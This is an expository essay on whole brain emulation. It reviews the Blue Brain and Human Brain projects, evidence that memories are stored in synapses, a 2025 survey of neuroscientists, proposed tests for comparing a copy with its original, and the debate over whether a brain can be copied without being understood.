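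By 2024 the project had a model with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The model represented a young rat, but the modellers had to fill gaps with data from mice and adult rats. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that their method produces possible wiring diagrams that are only statistically realistic. The project ended in December 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software.

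Markram also led the proposal for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose in 2013 for ten years of funding, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project's best-known goal was to simulate the whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its management and narrow aims. After a mediation report in 2015, the project replaced its leadership and shifted towards building shared research tools.

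The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a data service called EBRAINS and new kinds of brain-inspired computer, but no simulation of a human brain. Its researchers also used scans of individual epilepsy patients to build models of their brains, to help surgeons find where seizures begin. Each model is specific to one patient, but it represents the brain only at the level of whole regions and contains none of the patient's memories.

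Neither project tried to map one brain and reproduce it, so neither tested whether an individual copy is possible. But their record counts against forecasts based mainly on computing power, because supercomputers improved about as much as Markram expected and his team still lacked the measurements to put into them.

### Whether memories remain in a preserved brain

A copy made from dead tissue can only include memories stored in the tissue's structure. Heart surgery provides good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous electrical activity. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation until the brain falls electrically silent, and patients generally wake up with their old memories.

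Experiments on mice link particular memories to synapses. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) trained mice to stay on a rotating rod and labelled the synapses that grew during training. When they used light to shrink those synapses, the mice lost the skill. Shrinking synapses that had grown during a different task, in the same part of the cortex, did not disrupt it. Electron microscopes can measure synapse size, so at least some of what an animal learns seems to be visible in images of its brain.

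Other findings suggest that synapses do not store everything a brain learns. In 2014 Johansson and colleagues trained single cells in the ferret cerebellum to pause their firing at a set time after a signal. The cells learned the timing even though the signal was electrical stimulation of their own inputs, which suggests that something inside the cell stored the interval. A map of the wiring alone would miss such a memory, but one that included the right molecules might capture it.

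Linssen and Koene point out that mistakes in the map could damage memories too. If software overlooks synapses, the copy could have something like amnesia. How much it forgot would depend on how widely the brain spreads each memory, and nobody has measured this well enough to set an acceptable error rate.

### What neuroscientists expect

In *What are memories made of?*, published in 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that it maintains long-term memories mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. The respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or at what scale.

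The survey's median respondent put the chance that any long-term memories could be extracted from a static snapshot of a brain's structure at about 40%, and gave the same figure for whether someone could, in theory, create a whole brain emulation from a preserved brain. The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. Researchers' backgrounds and expertise made no significant difference to their views on extracting memories.

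The first figure is about extracting "any" memories, and recovering a single memory would count, so a neuroscientist could think this likely and still doubt that anyone will recover a whole lifetime of them. The respondents also chose to take part, and Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them. Both facts are reasons not to treat 40% as a precise measure of opinion in the field, though neither makes the results wrong.

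A survey like this can show that the idea is neither fringe nor settled among neuroscientists. It is much weaker evidence about whether copying will work, because nobody has yet recovered a memory this way and the respondents have no past results to learn from. The predicted dates are even weaker evidence, as Markram was a leading expert in 2009 and his forecast was wrong. The order of the dates is more informative, because the median respondent expected even the worm to take another 20 years, although its wiring has been available since 1986.

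Two researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute differ just as widely. Ila Fiete thinks transferring a mind to a computer could be possible, while Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with current knowledge.

### Testing a copy against its original

Researchers would have to test the original before the scan and give the copy the same tests later. Linssen and Koene describe two broad kinds of test. One compares network activity, including how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are and which neurons fire together. The other compares the people, using standard tests of memory, attention, language, movement and planning, and questions about their own past.

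A copy should match the original brain, so it can fail by scoring too high on a test. For example, a copy of a dyslexic person's brain should also be dyslexic.

A copy should match a person about as closely as her own repeated test scores match each other, because people do not score the same on a test twice. Suppose a woman's two attempts at a reaction test differ by 3 points, and two strangers typically differ by 15. If her copy differs from her by 4 points, it is about as close to her as she is to herself. If it differs by 14, it might be a good simulation of a person, but it is about as far from her as a stranger is.

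Personal memories are the best test of an individual copy, provided the answers are not already written down anywhere. Before the scan, the person being copied could write 40 questions about private events in her life, each with four possible answers, and seal the correct ones. A copy that guessed would get about 10 right and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 25 or more. Researchers should put the same questions to a copy of someone else and to a language model trained on her letters and diaries. If either did nearly as well as her copy, the questions would be too easy to guess.

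ZAPBench is already a standard test for predicting brain activity in small animals. A model receives 10 seconds of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and has to predict the next 30 seconds. The test is useful for comparing models, but its recordings contain only about one measurement a second, and it does not include the harder task of predicting the effect of switching particular neurons on or off.

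Linssen and Koene say nobody has agreed on which tests a copy should take or what scores it would need, and that even a comprehensive set of tests could not prove that a copy was faithful. They suggest that researchers might test the copy immediately after starting it, before life in a new body changes its personality and goals. That would be the fairest comparison with the original, but it would not reveal whether the copy's synapses were frozen, so researchers would also have to teach it something new and check weeks later whether it remembered.

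## Whether a brain can be copied without being understood

Researchers could run all of these tests on a copy without a theory of how the brain works, but people disagree about whether anyone could build a copy that passes them without such a theory. If that is possible, copying might succeed even if the brain's principles are too complicated for people to understand. If it isn't, copying is not an alternative to finding the principles, because anyone who wants a copy has to find many of them first.

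### Running old software on a new machine

Sandberg and Bostrom think someone copying a brain has to know how each piece is organised and how it responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way. If the brain links related ideas by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, an accurate simulation of the neurons would produce the rhythm and the links, even if its builders never thought to look for either. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) describes this as copying intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

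Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec about software, gives the best argument for this view in John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Suppose someone wants to run an old program on a new computer. She could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program on that.

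The second method doesn't require her to understand the program. The 6502 processor that Jonas and Kording studied has only 56 kinds of instruction. Once an emulator correctly reproduces these and the rest of the console's hardware, it can run games its programmer has never seen. This is possible because engineers build computers in layers. As an article in The New Atlantis explains, each layer needs one below it but could work with a different one.

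In Hanson's comparison, the brain's cells are the old machine, and a person's memories and skills are the software. He says copying a brain would require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He expects all three within roughly a century. He is more cautious about the date in his book *The Age of Em*, where he allows up to a thousand years for scientists to understand brain cells in detail. But he calls emulating their signal processing "a matter of when, not if".

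### Whether the brain has a layer to copy

The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the comparison with computers in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*. He points out that engineers design a processor to a specification, which lists exactly what an emulator has to reproduce and what it can ignore. Nobody designed the brain, so modellers have to guess which details matter. Lee expects their small errors to grow until the whole simulation is wrong, as errors do in long-range weather forecasts.

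Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) that brains differ from the weather because they evolved to process signals. A device that processes signals reliably has to keep them separate from most of the other physical activity inside it, so modellers should be able to ignore most of that activity. He noted that people still think fairly well after a knock on the head or moderate amounts of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. He also mentioned artificial ears, which about 200,000 people had at the time.

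Lee's comparison with the weather proves less than he thinks. Forecasters can't predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next year, but a climate model can produce cold winters there. Similarly, a copy of a person needs her habits and memories but doesn't have to reproduce the exact thoughts she would have had next March. Errors in the rules for changing synapses would be more serious, because they could gradually alter those habits and memories.

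Hanson's evidence from artificial ears is also weaker than it looks. A cochlear implant divides sound into frequency bands and stimulates a different part of the inner ear for each. Its designers knew that position in the inner ear represents pitch, so they could build a replacement from that principle without modelling the ear's cells one by one.

Thompson's evolved chip circuit relied on electrical side effects, which shows that evolution doesn't always keep signals separate. But that circuit was fragile, and a brain has to keep working through fevers, minor injuries and ageing. Natural selection would probably remove most mechanisms that fragile, though it might keep many sturdier ones.

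Hanson's goal is also easier than copying an individual. He wants emulations that can replace human workers, and says the equivalent of people on mild drugs would be good enough. An emulation of an accountant might still do her job without any of her childhood memories.

### Mechanisms that a modeller might miss

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, argues that copying a brain without understanding it is much harder than it sounds. He expects a working copy to look like ordinary machine-learning software, with readable learning algorithms and sensibly named quantities such as "prediction error". Its builders would fill it with what one person had learned, taken from a scan of her brain, and would not need to understand that content. He does not expect a program to work if it is just an enormous list of neurons, each with its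 measured properties and connections.

His first example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that make the hormone oxytocin. During suckling, these neurons all fire a burst together every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and his colleagues wanted to know how the cells synchronise, since no synapses or electrical junctions link them.

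Early experiments showed that oxytocin released inside the brain was involved, but a full explanation took another twenty years. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as a neuron's inputs. These chemicals spread to neighbouring cells without crossing a synapse.

These cells release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling, and that description is enough for someone who needs only the function. Leng's group needed decades to reproduce the pulses from the cells up, although they knew what result they wanted and the cells were unusually accessible. A modeller who didn't know about the pulses might simulate the synapses perfectly, see no synchronised bursts and have no reason to think anything was missing.

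The second example is taste aversion, in which an animal that feels sick a few hours after trying an unfamiliar food learns to avoid it. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, an area involved in taste. Within about half an hour, a new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons there. One lasts about three hours and the other about eight, so the neurons can still respond differently when the sickness begins.

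This would confuse researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds. They might give the same cell the same input on two days and get different results because the animal had tried a new food on one of those mornings. They could easily dismiss the difference as noise. Few people would mind if a copy lacked taste aversion, but Byrnes suspects that similar slow changes affect ordinary thinking, such as how easily someone recalls an idea from three hours earlier.

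His third example is a type of synapse in the thalamus, a structure that relays signals to the cortex. It joins three neurons instead of two, and one of them uses a dendrite as its output. A program that assumes every connection runs from one cell's axon to another cell's dendrite could not represent it correctly.

Receptors that simply let ions into a neuron are easy to model, but Byrnes also discusses receptors that start a chain of chemical reactions. Over minutes or days, these reactions may change which genes the cell uses, how its synapses learn or how much of a neuropeptide it makes. Cells other than neurons can matter too. For example, support cells called astrocytes have daily cycles of gene activity that influence when an animal is active.

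These examples are a serious problem for an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom list separately, that scientists can understand the brain's components well enough to simulate them accurately. But biologists found every one of these mechanisms, and a simulation can now include them. The examples show that scientists would have to measure more than synapses and spikes, but not that the list of things to measure is endless.

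### Counting the parts

Byrnes bases a general argument on the variety of components. Let *N* be the number of component types a copyist has to characterise, such as types of neuron and synapse, and let *M* be the number of functional parts a reverse engineer has to understand. Copying seems to save work if *N* is much smaller than *M*, as it would be if evolution had built a huge variety of circuits from a few standard cells.

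Byrnes suggests that *N* and *M* are about the same size. Low-level components vary widely, and he thinks there are at most hundreds or a few thousand functional parts, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Those genes have to specify the rest of the body as well as everything built into the brain's algorithms. What a person learns doesn't count towards *M*, since a reverse engineer would load it from the scan.

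His estimate of *N* is plausible. Researchers who measured gene activity in about four million mouse brain cells found a few thousand types of neuron. The limit on *M* is less certain because genes work in combinations, and 30 genes that can each be on or off have 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, possible combinations.

Neurons do use some proteins this way. Each one makes a random combination of surface proteins called protocadherins, which seems to help it tell its own branches from those of other cells. But all the combinations serve the same purpose, which a reverse engineer has to understand only once. Combinations therefore make it impossible to calculate a firm limit from the number of genes, but they don't refute Byrnes's rough estimate.

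The argument is weaker when it moves from the number of parts to the amount of work. If characterising one component takes *a* years of someone's work on average, and understanding one function takes *b*, then copying is the easier project when

*N* × *a* < *M* × *b*

Suppose the brain has 5,000 component types and 1,000 functions, and each function takes 30 years of work to understand. Understanding the brain would then take 30,000 years of work. Characterising all the component types would take 10,000 years if each took two years, but 50,000 if each took ten.

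Nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b*, but *a* could fall much faster than *b*, because laboratories can partly automate measurements of cells, whereas each function may need a new idea. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists' understanding of gene activity and electrical properties in single cells has improved by orders of magnitude in two decades. The oxytocin neurons show that *a* may still be large for cells with unexpected mechanisms.

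Counting parts also leaves out how they interact. A thousand parts can form 499,500 pairs, and someone who wants to understand the brain has to work out which of these matter and why. A copyist can let a computer calculate what the parts do together, as Shiu and colleagues did when they ran their fly model and found that one group of touch neurons cancels its own effect. Byrnes's argument doesn't account for the work this saves copyists.

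If his numbers are right, the same genes also keep the list of components manageably short. The argument would then show only that copying is about as hard as understanding, not that it is impossible.

### Knowing when the model is right

Byrnes's better argument is that errors in a simulation are hard to diagnose without understanding the circuit being copied. A modeller whose simulation behaves wrongly may not know whether she has left out a chemical, misjudged a connection or traced an axon to the wrong cell. If she knows what the circuit is for, she can judge which missing details are likely to matter. Otherwise she has to keep adding detail until the behaviour looks right, even though she may not know what the correct behaviour is.

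Koene, who has promoted emulation for decades, came to a similar view. By 2021 he considered it a bit naive to think that someone could scan a brain, assemble the mechanisms and get a working mind. Modellers have to check that they collected the right data and converted it into the right parameters. In his example, before asking whether a model is Steve's hippocampus, they have to check that it works like a human hippocampus. They therefore need to understand a great deal about human brains, but not what makes Steve's brain his.

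Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree. They claim that copying a brain requires little understanding of it, but they also write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because modellers have to recognise which data are relevant and test the results. The disagreement is therefore about how much understanding a copy needs.

Some tests of a brain simulation require little understanding of the brain. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's early goals is a simulation that produces a typical brain state, such as slow-wave sleep, which a neuroscientist can recognise in a recording without knowing what it is for. Kording and colleagues' proposed tests don't require a theory of the circuit either. But a model with the wrong mechanism can still produce slow waves, and nobody can record from every neuron in a human brain. Koene's position seems the most reasonable of the three.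 People trying to copy a brain can probably do without a full explanation of it, but they will need enough theory to decide what to measure and to notice when something is missing.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), doubts that copying can avoid the need for understanding. He first argues that a connectome would not be enough, because a wiring map leaves out dopamine, serotonin, neuropeptides and hormones such as testosterone, all of which affect behaviour. Some of them can make a neuron fire in a completely different pattern or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can quickly make someone sleepy, excited or delirious, probably without changing her wiring.

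Mandelbaum concludes that people who regard the mind as computation face an unwelcome choice. They can accept that some of the mind, such as consciousness, depends on its biological material, or they can say that the relevant computation happens below the level of neurons. The second option keeps copying possible in principle. But the lower the level, the more someone has to know and record to make the copy, and if every molecule matters, the project becomes hopeless.

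He adds that a copy made from wiring alone might have no motivation. It might never start a task, and its makers wouldn't know how to motivate it because they had copied the brain without understanding it. Shiu and colleagues' fly model, which has no hunger, is a small example of a similar problem.

This is a good argument against copying from a wiring map alone, but most serious proposals involve copying more than the wiring. Most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured a range of detail that extends as far as models that track neurotransmitters. Such a model can represent the local level of dopamine as a number that changes how nearby neurons respond. This is more detailed than modelling neurons alone, but far less detailed than simulating every molecule.

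Sandberg and Bostrom also claim nearly the opposite of Mandelbaum, that modellers need less understanding at lower levels, because scientists know the basic physics of molecules much better than they know what a brain area computes. The two claims are compatible if Mandelbaum means that copyists need more facts at lower levels and Sandberg and Bostrom mean that they need less theory. A copyist would want the highest level that still works, and finding that level is one reason she needs some theory.

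### Training a network to imitate one brain

Some people hope to avoid both cell-by-cell modelling and reverse engineering. They would train an artificial network on an individual's behaviour and brain activity until it predicted both. A reply to Byrnes's post describes a plan for doing this with a mouse, which came out of a workshop on emulation:

1. Researchers fill a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors, and attach sensors to the animal.
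2. They train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaves like the real one.
3. They train a second network to predict the first network's parameters from a scan of the mouse's brain.
4. They combine the two, so that they can use whatever data they have about an animal.

The plan relies on distillation, a standard method in which one network learns from the outputs of another and often acquires many of its abilities. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposes dividing the job among many networks. Each would learn to reproduce data from one brain region, and together they would learn to match whole-brain signals, such as those that scalp electrodes record. Researchers could later replace individual networks with more realistic simulations. Gwern suggests they might eventually copy a particular person by scanning only the regions that distinguish her from other people.

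Imitation doesn't require researchers to know about triple synapses or slow chemical processes in advance. If these affect the recordings, the network can learn their effects.

The main objection is that a network can match the outputs and work differently inside, like the two clock adders. The network would also have the same gap as a language model trained on someone's diary. If a memory affects neither what a person does nor the brain activity that researchers record, the network can't learn it from the data.

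A brain scan might supply the missing memory, which is why the third step of the mouse plan matters. But the second network would have to learn from many animals whose behaviour researchers had recorded at length before slicing their brains. Collecting enough examples would be expensive with mice and far harder with people. The first network's parameters might also contain nothing about memories that its mouse never used, so the second network would have no correct answers to learn from for those memories.

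Imitation could still produce something useful, such as a model that predicts how a patient will react to a drug. But imitation seems the least likely of the three methods to preserve what makes someone an individual, unless the scan supplies most of the detail about that person.

### Which would arrive first

The search for principles and the attempt to copy a brain would probably finish at different times. Byrnes, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), argues that people trying to emulate a brain would learn how its learning algorithms work along the way, and that somebody would then use those algorithms to build a new machine before the emulation was ready.

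This follows almost directly if Byrnes is right that copying a brain requires reverse engineering it. Someone copying a brain would need the brain's learning rules and a detailed record of one person's brain, while someone building brain-like AI would need only the rules. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* presents discovering such rules as a reason to build emulations.

If Hanson is right, it is less certain which would come first. Researchers could accurately simulate a piece of cortex without being able to explain it, much as AI companies can run language models they don't understand. Engineers might still be able to train the simulated piece on new tasks. They would then have a brain-like machine before anyone had scanned a whole person, but they still couldn't clearly state the principles it works by.

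AI that owes little to neuroscience is further ahead than either reverse engineering the brain or copying one. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all, and the median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey expected it several decades later. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work. If so, there would be little commercial reason to finish one, although people might still want copies for medical research or in the hope of living longer.

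Advanced AI could shorten the wait for copies of individual brains by tracing neurons, designing experiments and finding errors in models. Capable AI will therefore most likely come first, followed by machines built on the brain's learning rules, if there is still demand for them, and then by individual copies. The copies could come decades later or much sooner, depending on how much AI speeds up the laboratory work.

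### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could test the main disagreement on small circuits whose function the modellers don't know. One team would measure a circuit's cells and connections and remove anything from the data that would identify it. A second team would build a simulation from those data alone and predict what the circuit does. A third would compare the predictions with recordings from living animals. The oxytocin neurons would be a good choice if the modellers didn't recognise them. Hanson's view would look much stronger if the simulations repeatedly produced behaviour that their builders hadn't expected and that the living animals also showed. Byrnes's view would look much stronger if modellers usually had to see the correct behaviour before they could find what their simulation was missing.

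A second kind of evidence will come from ordinary research. As biologists characterise more types of neuron, they can record how often a new type needs a mechanism that existing models lack. If the first 500 types required 60 new mechanisms and the second 500 required three, the list of mechanisms would be nearly complete, and people trying to copy a brain could reasonably expect to finish it. If the second 500 required another 60, they would have to expect many more.

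Copying a brain by imitation needs a different test. Researchers could teach a mouse to find water in a particular maze, then record its behaviour and brain activity for months without letting it see the maze again. They would train a network only on those recordings and put the simulated mouse in a simulation of the same maze. If it went straight to the water, and networks trained on mice that had never learned the maze did not, the recordings would have captured a memory that the mouse had no need to use while it was being recorded.
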